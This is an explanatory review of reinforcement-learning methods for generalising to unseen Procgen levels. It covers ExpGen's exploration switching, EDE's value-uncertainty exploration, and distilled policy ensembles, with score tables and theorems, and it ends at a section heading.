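*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* introduced ExpGen, which, when the ensemble disagrees, switches to a separate policy trained to explore. In a maze, this policy heads for unvisited corridors, while random steps like LEEP's tend to cancel out and leave the agent near where it got stuck.

ExpGen relies on the finding that agents trained to explore 200 mazes also explore new mazes well, while agents trained to solve the same mazes often fail in new ones.

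### A maze with hidden walls

Many methods for improving play on held-out levels try to make a policy invariant to irrelevant details. In BigFish, for example, the colours of the fish vary between levels, and a policy that ignores colour should cope with new colours. This is harder in Maze because the right route depends on the walls and the goal, and these are what change between levels.

To test the limits of invariance, the researchers hid the walls and the goal. The agent saw only its own position, so its starting position was the only clue in the first image to which maze it was in. They gave the agent a memory and trained it on 128 of these mazes. It learned to solve about 85% of the training mazes, but did no better than a random policy in new ones.

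Removing visual detail did not stop the agent from memorizing levels, because it could still work out which training maze it was in by bumping into walls. After enough moves, the walls it had found would match only one training maze, and it could then follow the route it had memorized for that maze.

The experiment leaves open whether a better image network could read new mazes more reliably. Results from 2026, described below, suggest that using one helps.

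### A policy trained to explore

ExpGen's exploration policy is trained without the game's score. It is rewarded for spreading its time evenly over all the states it can reach in an episode, which maximizes the entropy of the states it visits. An agent that never moves has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its time equally among 32 squares has an entropy of 5 bits. PPO's entropy bonus rewards randomness in the choice of actions, so an agent can earn it while jittering on the spot.

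Counting visits is impractical when every state is an image, so the researchers use distances between images instead. At each step the exploration policy earns

r = log ‖s − s_near‖

where s is the current image and s_near is its second-closest match among the earlier images of the same episode. To save computation, they first shrink the images from 64 by 64 pixels to 21 by 21. An image unlike the earlier ones earns a high reward, and repetition earns a low one.

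Using the second-closest match should let a mouse leave a dead end with little penalty. On the way back out it crosses each square for the second time, so the closest earlier image is identical to the current one, but the second-closest is not. Only a third visit would bring a heavy penalty. The researchers chose this setting because it gave ExpGen its best Maze score, 8.3, though the alternatives, from the closest to the tenth-closest match, all scored at least 7.8.

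The exploration policy also has a memory, which it needs to keep track of where it has been. In Maze it earned over 90% of the reward earned by a hand-written wall-following rule, so it had learned to explore well. It had also learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and cuts off the reward. The exploration policy can bring the agent to a new part of the maze, but another policy has to finish the level.

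The researchers compared exploration with ordinary reward seeking after training on 200 levels. They express the generalisation gap as a percentage of the training score:

| Generalisation gap | Maze | Jumper | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration policy | 1.7% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Reward-seeking policy | 38.8% | 27.5% | 13.1% |

Exploration had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja. The 1.7% figure is probably an underestimate. The search over nearest-neighbour settings gives a gap of 7.7% for the setting that ExpGen uses and 12.7% to 19.7% for the others. Percentages are also a rough way to compare two kinds of reward, since adding a constant to every exploration reward would change the percentage but not the agent's behaviour. Even so, all of these gaps are well below 38.8%.

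The researchers suggest that an agent trained on the game's reward overfits easily because it learns one specific behaviour for each level, while exploration is more varied and harder to memorize. The exploration policy also can't memorize where the rewards are, because its training never uses them. The researchers leave open why this policy works so well on new wall layouts.

### Ten votes and a switch

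ExpGen also trains ten ordinary reward-seeking policies on the same 200 levels, without memory and without LEEP's penalty for disagreement. In a held-out level, the agent then repeats these steps:

1. Each of the ten policies draws an action from its own probabilities for the current image.
2. If at least k of the ten actions match, the agent takes that action. In Maze, k is 6.
3. If fewer than k match, the agent draws a random number n and follows the exploration policy for n steps.
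4. The ten policies vote again.

The number n is drawn from a geometric distribution with parameter 0.5. Half of the time it is 1, a quarter of the time it is 2 and an eighth of the time it is 3, with an average of 2. It is random because a fixed number could trap the agent in a loop, where exploration takes it to a square and the policies then agree on an action that takes it straight back.

In a made-up episode, a mouse starts one square to the left of a junction, and the cheese is down the lower branch and around a corner.

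| Step | Votes | Who decides | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 right, 1 up | Ensemble | Right, to the junction |
| 2 | 5 up, 4 down, 1 right | Exploration policy, n = 1 | Down |
| 3 | 7 up, 3 down | Ensemble | Up, back to the junction |
| 4 | 5 up, 4 down, 1 right | Exploration policy, n = 3 | Down |
| 5 | None | Exploration policy | Down |
| 6 | None | Exploration policy | Left, around the corner |
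| 7 | 10 left | Ensemble | Left, to the cheese |

At step 3, seven policies agree on the wrong direction. If n were always 1, the mouse could go back and forth until time ran out. With a random n, each attempt has a one in four chance of lasting at least three steps, which is enough to get around the corner. A Maze episode allows up to 500 steps, so the mouse has time for several attempts.

The vote may also show disagreement where there is none. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that only 4 to 11 of Procgen's 15 actions have distinct effects, depending on the game. Two policies can therefore choose different actions that have the same effect, and the rule as written would count these as different votes.

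The researchers tuned k separately for each game. It is 8 in Heist and BigFish, 6 in Maze, 4 in Jumper, 2 in seven other games and 1 in the remaining five. When k is 1, any vote is enough and the agent never explores. When k is 2, it should rarely explore, since at least two of ten policies would agree 98% of the time even if they chose among 15 actions at random. Exploration therefore plays a substantial part in at most four of the 16 games.

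### Scores in all 16 games

The researchers used Procgen's usual easy setting. They also combined ExpGen with IDAAC, a method that trains separate networks for the policy and the value function and discourages the policy from relying on irrelevant features. In this version, IDAAC trains the ten reward-seeking policies instead of PPO. The average held-out scores were:

| Game | k | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
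|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Miner | 2 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Climber | 2 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Plunder | 2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| CaveFlyer | 2 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Chaser | 2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
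| Dodgeball | 2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Ninja | 2 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| StarPilot | 1 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| FruitBot | 1 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| BossFight | 1 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| CoinRun | 1 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Leaper | 1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

Maze and Heist give 10 points for success and nothing otherwise, so the average scores of ExpGen with PPO correspond to solving 83% of new Maze levels and 74% of new Heist levels. Heist is harder because the agent must collect coloured keys and open the matching locks before it can reach a gem.

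ExpGen with PPO did worse than plain PPO on Plunder and Leaper and tied with it on FruitBot. Its lead on StarPilot can't come from exploration, because k is 1 there. It trailed IDAAC badly on BigFish and Plunder, where ignoring irrelevant visual details is more useful. Combining ExpGen with IDAAC kept IDAAC's strengths and more than doubled its score on Heist. The combination had the best overall results in the comparison but did not help on Dodgeball.

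ExpGen also uses far more experience. Under the listed settings, each of its eleven networks trains for 25 million steps, 275 million in total, whereas the four LEEP members in the original experiments shared one agent's budget. Longer training alone would not close the gap on Maze, where PPO scored only 5.8 after 50 million steps.

### LEEP's low scores

LEEP scored far below PPO on several games, including StarPilot (3.2 against 24.9), Miner (1.1 against 7.8) and BossFight (0.5 against 7.4). The researchers ran the original LEEP code with its prescribed settings, which they discussed with the LEEP team. When they could not reproduce a published score exactly, they used the published one, which favoured LEEP. They could do this for only four of the 16 games, because the original experiments had no scores for the other twelve.

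These scores are low because LEEP failed to learn the games in the first place. Even on the training levels, it scored only 5.3 on StarPilot, 1.9 on Miner and 0.3 on BossFight. Keshari found that an agent acting at random scored 1.67, 1.17 and 0.09 on held-out levels of the same three games. LEEP was therefore no better than chance on new Miner levels, and doubling its training to 50 million steps did not help. The settings that worked on Maze may not suit these games. The scores are weak evidence about how well LEEP's idea carries over to new levels.

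Dodgeball was an exception. After 50 million steps, LEEP scored 4.6, against 3.8 for ExpGen and 3.7 for PPO. This fits the late advantage that Ghosh and colleagues reported.

In Heist, random play scores 3.15, which is above PPO's 2.4 and only moderately below LEEP's 4.5. Keshari also trained PPO agents on Heist for 8 million steps. They solved about 29% of new levels when they drew actions from their probabilities, but only about 5% when they always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may keep repeating a failing route, much like the one that kept walking into the same wall. ExpGen's switch to exploration is meant to break such loops.

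### What the exploration policy adds

To test whether the exploration policy mattered, the researchers had the agent act randomly instead whenever the ensemble disagreed, and its Maze score fell from 8.2 to 6.2. Plain PPO scored 5.6, so most of ExpGen's improvement comes from the exploration policy. The size of the ensemble made little difference, with four policies scoring 8.0 and ten scoring 8.2.

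They also tried to do without the ensemble by training a single policy on a mixture of the two rewards:

total reward = β × exploration reward + (1 − β) × game reward

They tested values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 with several discount factors. The best combination, with both β and the discount factor low, beat plain PPO on new mazes, but every version did worse than ExpGen. One likely reason is that the two rewards conflict at the goal, which the game rewards the agent for reaching but the exploration reward teaches it to avoid. ExpGen avoids this conflict by training the two behaviours separately and switching between them.

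### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

A wrong turn in Maze only wastes time. The researchers acknowledge that in other settings a single wrong action could be disastrous, so an agent should limit its exploration there. When the agent is least sure what to do, ExpGen instead switches to an exploration policy that ignores the task's reward.

The proposed remedy is to add an ensemble of advantage functions, which estimate how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. The agent would weight the votes by these estimates and would not take an action that was consistently estimated to be bad.

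This proposal is untested and has two weaknesses. The advantage estimates would come from the same training levels as the votes, so both could miss a danger that never appeared there. Weighting the votes would also not be enough, because the exploration policy acts when the ensemble disagrees, and its actions would need the same check.

The exploration policy has some reason to avoid dying, since death ends the episode and stops further reward. But this doesn't discourage damage that lets the episode continue. If breaking something produced an unusual image, the exploration reward would even encourage it.

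### Later work and current scores

Ev Zisselman, who also led the work on ExpGen, applied the same idea to learning from human demonstrations in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers played Maze and Heist twice, once with the whole level visible and once "blindfolded", with everything hidden except the agent's immediate surroundings. When blindfolded, they had to explore, and their Maze games took 52 steps on average instead of 29. A network with memory then learned to imitate the recorded actions, with the full image as input in both cases.

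With demonstrations from 100 Maze levels, the network that imitated blindfolded players scored 6.37 on new levels, while the one that imitated ordinary players scored 3.35. More than doubling the ordinary players' demonstrations, so that the second network had at least as many steps to learn from as the first, raised its score only to 3.65.

Zisselman and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far the imitator falls short of the best policy on new tasks. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the task that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving the information therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. But hiding too much information can leave the demonstrator unable to do the task. When the researchers added heavy noise to the camera images in a robot experiment, the human operators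 succeeded in only 58% of attempts.

Other researchers have raised Procgen scores by changing the network instead of exploring at test time. To compare methods across games, they usually rescale each game's score so that 0 is trivial play and 1 is roughly the best achievable. In the results above, the average rescaled score is 0.42 for ExpGen with PPO, 0.50 for IDAAC and 0.58 for ExpGen with IDAAC.

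Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, reached 0.64. They used a larger network that takes the last 16 images instead of one and has filters that detect patterns over time. Their algorithm, VSOP, uses uncertainty about the policy to guide exploration during training. They used the same settings for every game, whereas ExpGen tunes k for each. PPO did not get the same benefit from a smaller version of their network.

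*Impoola* (2025) made a simpler change to the usual image network, averaging each final feature map over the whole image. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) combined this network with sharper images of 112 by 112 pixels. They report an interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the results) of 0.67 with plain PPO, compared with 0.53 for the best version of the standard network. Jesson and Jiang had reached 0.70 on the same measure.

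Sharper images helped in Maze and Heist as well as in games with small moving targets. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that they let the agent see distant corridors and keys more clearly. Blurry images may therefore have caused some of the difficulty in these games, and a better network can partly overcome this problem without exploration at test time.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026) averages the predictions of 16 value networks and ignores their disagreement when choosing actions. Its strengths are the opposite of ExpGen's. It scored 54.9 on StarPilot and 16.0 on Dodgeball, a game on which, according to the ExpGen paper, all known methods did poorly. But it scored only 2.0 on Maze and 1.0 on Heist, which are both below zero after normalization. The reported overall average of 0.40 is correct only if these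 two negative scores are counted as zero; otherwise the average is 0.34.

ExpGen no longer has the best average across the 16 games. It is less clear whether it still leads on Maze and Heist, because Jesson and Jiang lacked the computing power to rerun it, and Trumpp and colleagues compared image networks rather than exploration methods. ExpGen can use any reward-seeking agents in its ensemble, so these stronger networks could replace its ten PPO policies.

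## EDE: using value uncertainty to explore during training

Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE) uses disagreement among its value predictions to steer the agent towards parts of the training levels that it knows little about. This disagreement has no effect on how the agent plays a new level, unlike in ExpGen, which explores in the held-out level whenever its policies disagree. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has seen more of its training levels acts better in new ones, even when the extra knowledge doesn't help it in training.

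### A grid with two starting corners

In the paper's simplest example, an agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid. It earns 2 points for reaching the top-right corner and loses 0.04 for every other step. It starts in the top-left corner in training and in the bottom-left corner in the test, so the context is the starting square. The agent uses a table instead of a neural network, with one Q-value for each action in each square.

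In training, the best route runs along the top row and earns 1.88 points. An agent that has learned only this row already acts optimally in training, but its value estimates for the bottom-left corner may be little better than guesses. The best route from that corner earns 1.72 points, while an agent that wanders until the 250-step limit loses 10 points.

The researchers compared two ways to explore. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The upper-confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried. It picks the action with the highest

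Q(s, a) + c · √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s.

Both agents quickly became optimal in training. The UCB agent reliably found the best route from the new corner. The ε-greedy agent did much worse, and its results varied widely between runs, even at its best setting of acting at random 90% of the time.

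The best setting for UCB was c = 45. At this setting, an action the agent has tried 100 times in 10,000 steps still gets a bonus of about 14, seven times the reward at the goal. In effect, the agent spends training taking whichever action it has tried least in each square. Q-learning still works because it can estimate the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one.

An existing theorem helps explain the result. It shows that the number of steps Q-learning needs to get every value right is inversely proportional to how often the agent tries its least-tried combination of state and action. Learning from whole episodes instead of single steps also helped. Methods that did this beat the ε-greedy agent but not the UCB agent.

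### From a new corner to a new image

The grid is easier than Procgen in that the agent could have visited the test corner during training. A held-out Procgen level can contain images that the agent would never see even if it explored every training level thoroughly.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* how exploration might help even then. In their example, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training contexts has its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that always takes the shortest route sees each colour with only one correct action, so it can learn to act on colour alone. If it also visits the other arms, it sees every colour with every correct action, so colour no longer predicts which action is correct. In their experiment, an ordinary PPO agent solved all four training contexts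 but failed on a white background, while an agent trained from all the arms did better there.

Jiang and colleagues give a similar example based on BigFish, where the agent must eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. If the smaller fish that the agent can reach fastest is always above it in training, "move up" works as well as "avoid the big fish". An agent that has encountered the big fish from several directions has evidence to tell the two rules apart.

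### An ensemble of value distributions

Visit counts are impractical with images, so EDE uses disagreement instead. It builds on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the distribution of each action's return, not just its average. The network outputs 200 quantiles for each action. The middle quantiles, for example, mark the return the agent has an even chance of beating.

EDE has five of these output networks, called heads, on top of one shared image network. The heads start from different weights and train on different random batches of experience. Let θᵢⱼ be quantile j as predicted by head i, with M heads and N quantiles. Let θ̄ⱼ be the average of quantile j over the heads, and let Q be the average of all the θ̄ⱼ. Then

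epistemic variance = (1/NM) Σⱼ Σᵢ (θᵢⱼ − θ̄ⱼ)²

aleatoric variance = (1/N) Σⱼ (θ̄ⱼ − Q)²

The epistemic part measures how far the heads differ on each quantile. The aleatoric part measures how widely the return varies in the heads' combined prediction. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) proposed this split in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and proved that the two parts add up to the variance of all the predicted quantiles taken together.

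A made-up case with two heads and two quantiles shows how it works. All three actions have a Q-value of 5:

| Action | Head A | Head B | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gamble | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar, steady return | 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Same average, different spread | 0, 10 | 4, 6 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

In the last row, the heads agree about the average return but not about the risk, and EDE counts this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The DQN ensemble of Charpentier and colleagues counts only disagreement about the average as epistemic, so it would assign all 13 units to aleatoric uncertainty.

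### Why total variance leads to noise

During training, EDE chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + φ · σ(s, a)

where σ is the square root of the epistemic variance and φ sets the strength of exploration. With φ = 1, the familiar gamble in the table scores 5 and the unfamiliar action scores 8, so the agent tries the unfamiliar one. If σ came from the total variance instead, the gamble would score 10 and still win. Taking the gamble again would not lower its bonus, because more data does not make it less random.

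Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, in which an agent gets stuck because it mistakes noise for novelty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when agents choose which past experiences to learn from. Agents that favoured experiences with large prediction errors kept returning to the noisiest ones.

Procgen's transitions are deterministic, but returns can still look noisy to the agent. Two training levels can look the same at one moment, but different fish can then appear, so the same image can precede different returns. Jiang and colleagues classify this as aleatoric uncertainty because more training on the same levels would not reveal which level an image came from. However, when they told a DQN agent which training level it was in, its training return did not improve, so confusion between levels may matter less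 than this argument suggests.

### 64 workers with different exploration rates

Once the agent plays its training levels well, it may rarely visit the less useful parts of them, and its network may forget what it learned there. To prevent this, EDE collects experience with 64 parallel copies of the agent, called workers, which share the same weights but explore to different degrees. Worker k of K replaces φ with

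φ · λ^(1 + αk/(K − 1))

With the chosen settings of φ = 30, λ = 0.6 and α = 7, the strength of exploration ranges from about 18 for the worker that explores most to about 0.5 for the one that explores least. All the workers add to one store of experience. The mix of exploration strengths stays the same throughout training, so the store keeps receiving unusual experience.

Each update trains all five heads, but only one of them, chosen at random, also adjusts the shared image network. When every head adjusted it, test scores fell. With five heads, a training step takes about 2.5 times as long as in QR-DQN. In a small test, three heads performed about as well as five.

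### Results on Procgen

The researchers used Procgen's usual easy setting and averaged five runs. They tuned its settings on BigFish alone. These are some of the scores on training levels and on new ones:

| Game | PPO, new | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, new | EDE, training | EDE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
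| BigFish | 3.7 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Jumper | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Climber | 5.6 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Plunder | 5.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EDE scores about four times as high as IDAAC on Dodgeball. But on new levels, it beats PPO in only eight of the 16 games and IDAAC in only five.

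Jiang and colleagues report that EDE clearly beats IDAAC on the median and interquartile mean of the rescaled scores. But rescaling the scores in their game-by-game table in the usual way gives IDAAC the higher median (0.53 against 0.39) and mean (0.50 against 0.34). The table's IDAAC scores come from earlier work that tuned the method for each game, so the comparison they report probably used a weaker version of IDAAC.

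EDE failed in different ways on Miner and Heist. On Miner, it hardly learned the training levels. On Heist, it learned the training levels better than IDAAC did but scored only 1.5 on new levels, about half of what random play earned in Keshari's tests, which used a different set-up. Keshari notes that EDE acts at random on only 5% of test steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. It may therefore get stuck in the kind of loop that ExpGen tries to break.

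### What is lost without the split

EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN with ordinary ε-greedy exploration. Adding the UCB bonus to QR-DQN helped more than adding the different exploration rates, and the full method did better than either.

The bonus was harmful when the agent could not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Ordinary DQNs predict only average returns, and the researchers argue that the variance across an ensemble of them therefore mixes both kinds. DQN scored lower on new levels with a UCB bonus based on this variance than with plain ε-greedy exploration.

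That comparison also changes the type of value network. A more controlled test kept the QR-DQN ensemble and changed only the variance used in the bonus. Total variance gave significantly lower scores than epistemic variance on both training and new levels. Both versions average the same number of heads, so averaging can't explain the difference.

Clements and colleagues found that failing to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty also made an agent less safe. In their small grid, the short route to the goal ran along a cliff, where wind sometimes blew the agent off. They built cautious agents that avoided actions with high aleatoric uncertainty. One agent estimated this uncertainty from the spread of a single network's quantiles, which also reflects epistemic uncertainty. That agent took longer to find the safe route and fell more often than one that separated the two.

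### Crafter

Crafter is a survival game, similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as collecting resources and making tools. Its score favors unlocking a wide range of achievements, so an agent that always unlocked 11 and never the other 11 would score only about 9%. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the DQN variant it was built on, and 4.6% for PPO. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game, scored 10.0%, and LSTM-SPCNN, a specialized network, scored 12.1%.

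Every Crafter episode takes place in a new world, so there is no separate set of held-out levels. The researchers also changed Rainbow's value distribution, its batch size and the way it selects past experience, so exploration may not account for the whole improvement. Later scores are much higher. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports 58.1% after ten million steps, compared with 50.5% for human experts.

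### Does exploration explain the better scores?

In the grid, both agents were optimal in training and differed only in the test, but the Procgen results do not show this pattern. In the four games where EDE leads IDAAC most clearly, EDE also scores much higher on the training levels, so it may simply have learned those games better. Where the two score about the same in training, as in Climber and Jumper, EDE does worse on new levels. IDAAC has its own protection against overfitting, so a fairer test would compare EDE with a QR-DQN agent that had reached the same training score.

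Jiang and colleagues consider this explanation themselves. They compared seven earlier algorithms and found that higher training scores went with higher test scores in 10 of the 16 games. They regard better learning and broader knowledge of the levels as compatible explanations.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested the role of exploration more directly in Four Rooms, a small grid world where they could calculate the true value of every action. When they added some random moves to a DQN agent's experience, its training return hardly changed and its return in new layouts rose slightly, but its value estimates became less accurate on average.

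The likely reason is that the Bellman equation estimates an action's value from the value of the best next action. After an exploratory move, the agent may never try that next action, so it learns from an untested estimate. The researchers then tested EDE's idea of different exploration rates, using visit counts instead of an ensemble. This agent explored more of the training layouts than one trained with their own method, Explore-Go, but it had larger value errors and did worse in new layouts. More exploration is therefore not enough if the agent learns the wrong values. The experiment did not test EDE's ensemble, which might direct exploration better than counts do.

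More recent results also suggest that accurate values matter. The method in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* aims to stabilize value estimates rather than improve exploration. It outperforms PPO on most Procgen games, so a value-based agent can do well on new levels without using disagreement to explore.

### An untested warning signal

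The epistemic variance that EDE computes could serve as a warning in new levels, but Jiang and colleagues evaluate it only as a guide to exploration. They do not test whether it is higher in the held-out levels where the agent fails. Heist would be a good test, since the agent does well on the training levels and badly on new ones.

Some failures will probably go unnoticed. All five heads receive their input from the same image network, so if it discards the difference between a key and a gem, no head can respond to that difference. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues point out that ensemble members can also make the same error, so that they disagree little even though they are all wrong. To account for this, they add to the disagreement the squared gap between the ensemble's average prediction and a target based on the observed reward and next state. This works for learning from past experience,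 but an agent can't use it to detect an error before acting.

Exploration can show the agent what it should pursue only if the training levels contain the evidence. In the BigFish example, the agent can get that evidence by bumping into the big fish. In the training mazes with the yellow diagonal line, no amount of exploration would show whether to pursue the colour or the shape, because the two always appear together.

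## Distilled ensembles: averaging copies of a trained policy

ExpGen trains every member of its ensemble by reinforcement learning from scratch, and LEEP splits one agent's experience among its members. Weltevrede and colleagues use less computation. They train a single agent, train several new networks to copy it, and average the copies' outputs. In a small grid world, ten averaged copies solved more new layouts than the original agent.

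### Distillation and behaviour cloning

Policy distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a trained network, the teacher. Given recorded states s₁, …, sₙ, training reduces the average squared difference

(1/n) Σ (student(sᵢ) − teacher(sᵢ))²

When the agent chooses among a few actions, the outputs are the action probabilities. Researchers have used distillation to compress policies, speed up learning and merge several skills into one network. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) warns that the many versions of distillation look alike but can differ sharply in performance and even in what they optimize.

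Behaviour cloning is a special case of distillation in which the student is trained only on recorded states and the action taken in each. If a teacher assigns a probability of 70% to "left" and 30% to "right", a distilled student learns from both probabilities, while a cloned student learns from one sampled action. A distillation teacher can also label states that it would never visit itself. In cloning, the label is always the action the recorded agent took, even if it was a poor one.

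Earlier work found that a distilled student sometimes beats its teacher on new levels. One proposed reason is that the student learns from fixed targets, while the targets in reinforcement learning keep shifting as the agent improves. Weltevrede and colleagues wanted to know how many students to train and on which states.

### A bound with a sampling term and a coverage term

The theorem applies when a symmetry links the contexts. In the main example, a robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow must move its hand to a goal. During training, the shoulder sits at one of four points spaced 90° apart on a circle around the goal. During testing, it can sit anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which torques the joints need, so an agent whose actions didn't depend on the rotation would do equally well everywhere on the circle.

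Theorem 1 makes these assumptions:

- Every state that the best policy meets in a new context is a transformed (here, rotated) version of a training state, with the same best action.
- The students are infinitely wide networks that match the teacher on every recorded state.
- The teacher is optimal in the training contexts, though it may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere, and the recorded states include all those it visits in training contexts.
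- Rewards, next states and the policies' actions all change smoothly as the state changes.

Let J* be the best possible test return and J_N the test return of N averaged students. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

J* − J_N ≤ A · ( κ · C₁ + C₂(ε) / √N )

with A = L_R / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ · L_T · (1 + L)))

Here L_R, L_T and L limit how fast the rewards, the next states and the students' averaged action can change. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network design, the recorded states and the states the best policy visits in the test.

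The sampling term, C₂/√N, comes from the students' random starting weights. In an unfamiliar state, each student's output is slightly different, and averaging cancels some of this variation. Averaging 100 students reduces the sampling error to a tenth of that for a single student.

The coverage term, κ · C₁, depends on the training contexts. Here κ is the largest distance from any possible rotation to its nearest training rotation. The proof uses an earlier result that the output of an infinitely large ensemble changes by at most κ · C₁ when the scene rotates. Such an ensemble gives the right action in the training state, so its error in the rotated state is at most κ · C₁. A further result converts errors in actions into lost return.

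Adding members does not change the coverage term. Suppose the right torque in some new position is 2, and the students' outputs have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of 100 students has a standard deviation of only 0.04, but it still lies close to 1.5. An infinite ensemble would average exactly 1.5, which is still 0.5 too low.

The smoothness assumption is severe, because the formula holds only if γ · L_T · (1 + L) is below 1. If shifting the arm by a centimetre also shifts its next position by a centimetre, L_T is at least 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, L must then be below about 0.01, so the policy must apply nearly the same torque in every state. The hand-written teacher in the arm experiment flips one torque from −2 to 2 after 12 steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to that experiment. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments break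 several of the theorem's assumptions. They draw two practical suggestions from it, to average more students and to distil on more varied states.

### Results with the rotated arm

The experiment used small networks and 20 random seeds. In training contexts, every version earned a return of 1.16 or 1.17, which is also about the best possible in the test, since rotation doesn't make the task harder. With four training rotations, more students gave better test returns:

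| Students averaged | Test return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 ± 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.86 ± 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.98 ± 0.13 |

The researchers then used a single student and varied the number of training rotations. For rotations, κ works out as 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the largest angle between a new position and the nearest training position:

| Training rotations | θ | κ | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.39 |
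| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.11 |

One student trained on eight rotations beat the average of 100 students trained on four. With four rotations, the return fell short of the training return by 0.39 for one student and 0.19 for the average of 100. If the shortfall had come entirely from random differences between students and had shrunk in proportion to 1/√N, it would have dropped to about 0.04. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't predict these numbers, but they are consistent with an error that the students share and that averaging doesn't remove.

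In a harder version, the arm's starting pose varied as well. A single student trained on four combinations of shoulder position and pose scored 0.39 on new ones. The researchers then added 12 more starting poses at the same four shoulder positions. The score rose to 0.48 when they chose these poses to complete the rotational symmetry, and to 0.49 when they chose them at random. The added poses apparently don't have to complete the symmetry, which is useful for tasks where the symmetry is unknown. But the improvement is modest, and the teacher had trained on the full range of contexts, so it could label any added pose well, which a teacher limited to the training contexts might not be able to do.

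### Explore-Go: more starting points from the same levels

Explore-Go, which Weltevrede and colleagues developed in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, makes training data more varied without adding new levels. Each training episode begins with an exploration policy that, like ExpGen's, ignores the task's reward. After a random number of steps, the main agent takes over, treats its current state as the start of the episode, and learns only from what happens afterward.

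The main agent then tries to reach the goal from that unusual place, so it learns where its own choices lead from there. This lets Explore-Go avoid the inaccurate value estimates that hurt agents trained on more exploratory moves. Because Explore-Go changes only the starting points, it also works with PPO, which has to learn from its own recent behaviour. EDE's mix of exploration rates requires an algorithm such as DQN that can learn from other policies' experience.

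Explore-Go improved test returns for both DQN and PPO in Four Rooms, where the agent has to find its way through doorways to a goal. The exploration steps counted toward the training budget, so the main agent did better with less data to learn from. The method also helped in a first-person 3D maze. On Procgen, however, *Explore-Go* (2024) reports improvements in some games and none in others. Most of the successes are in tasks where the agent has to reach a particular place, so a different starting point gives it a new problem to solve.

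### Ten students in Four Rooms

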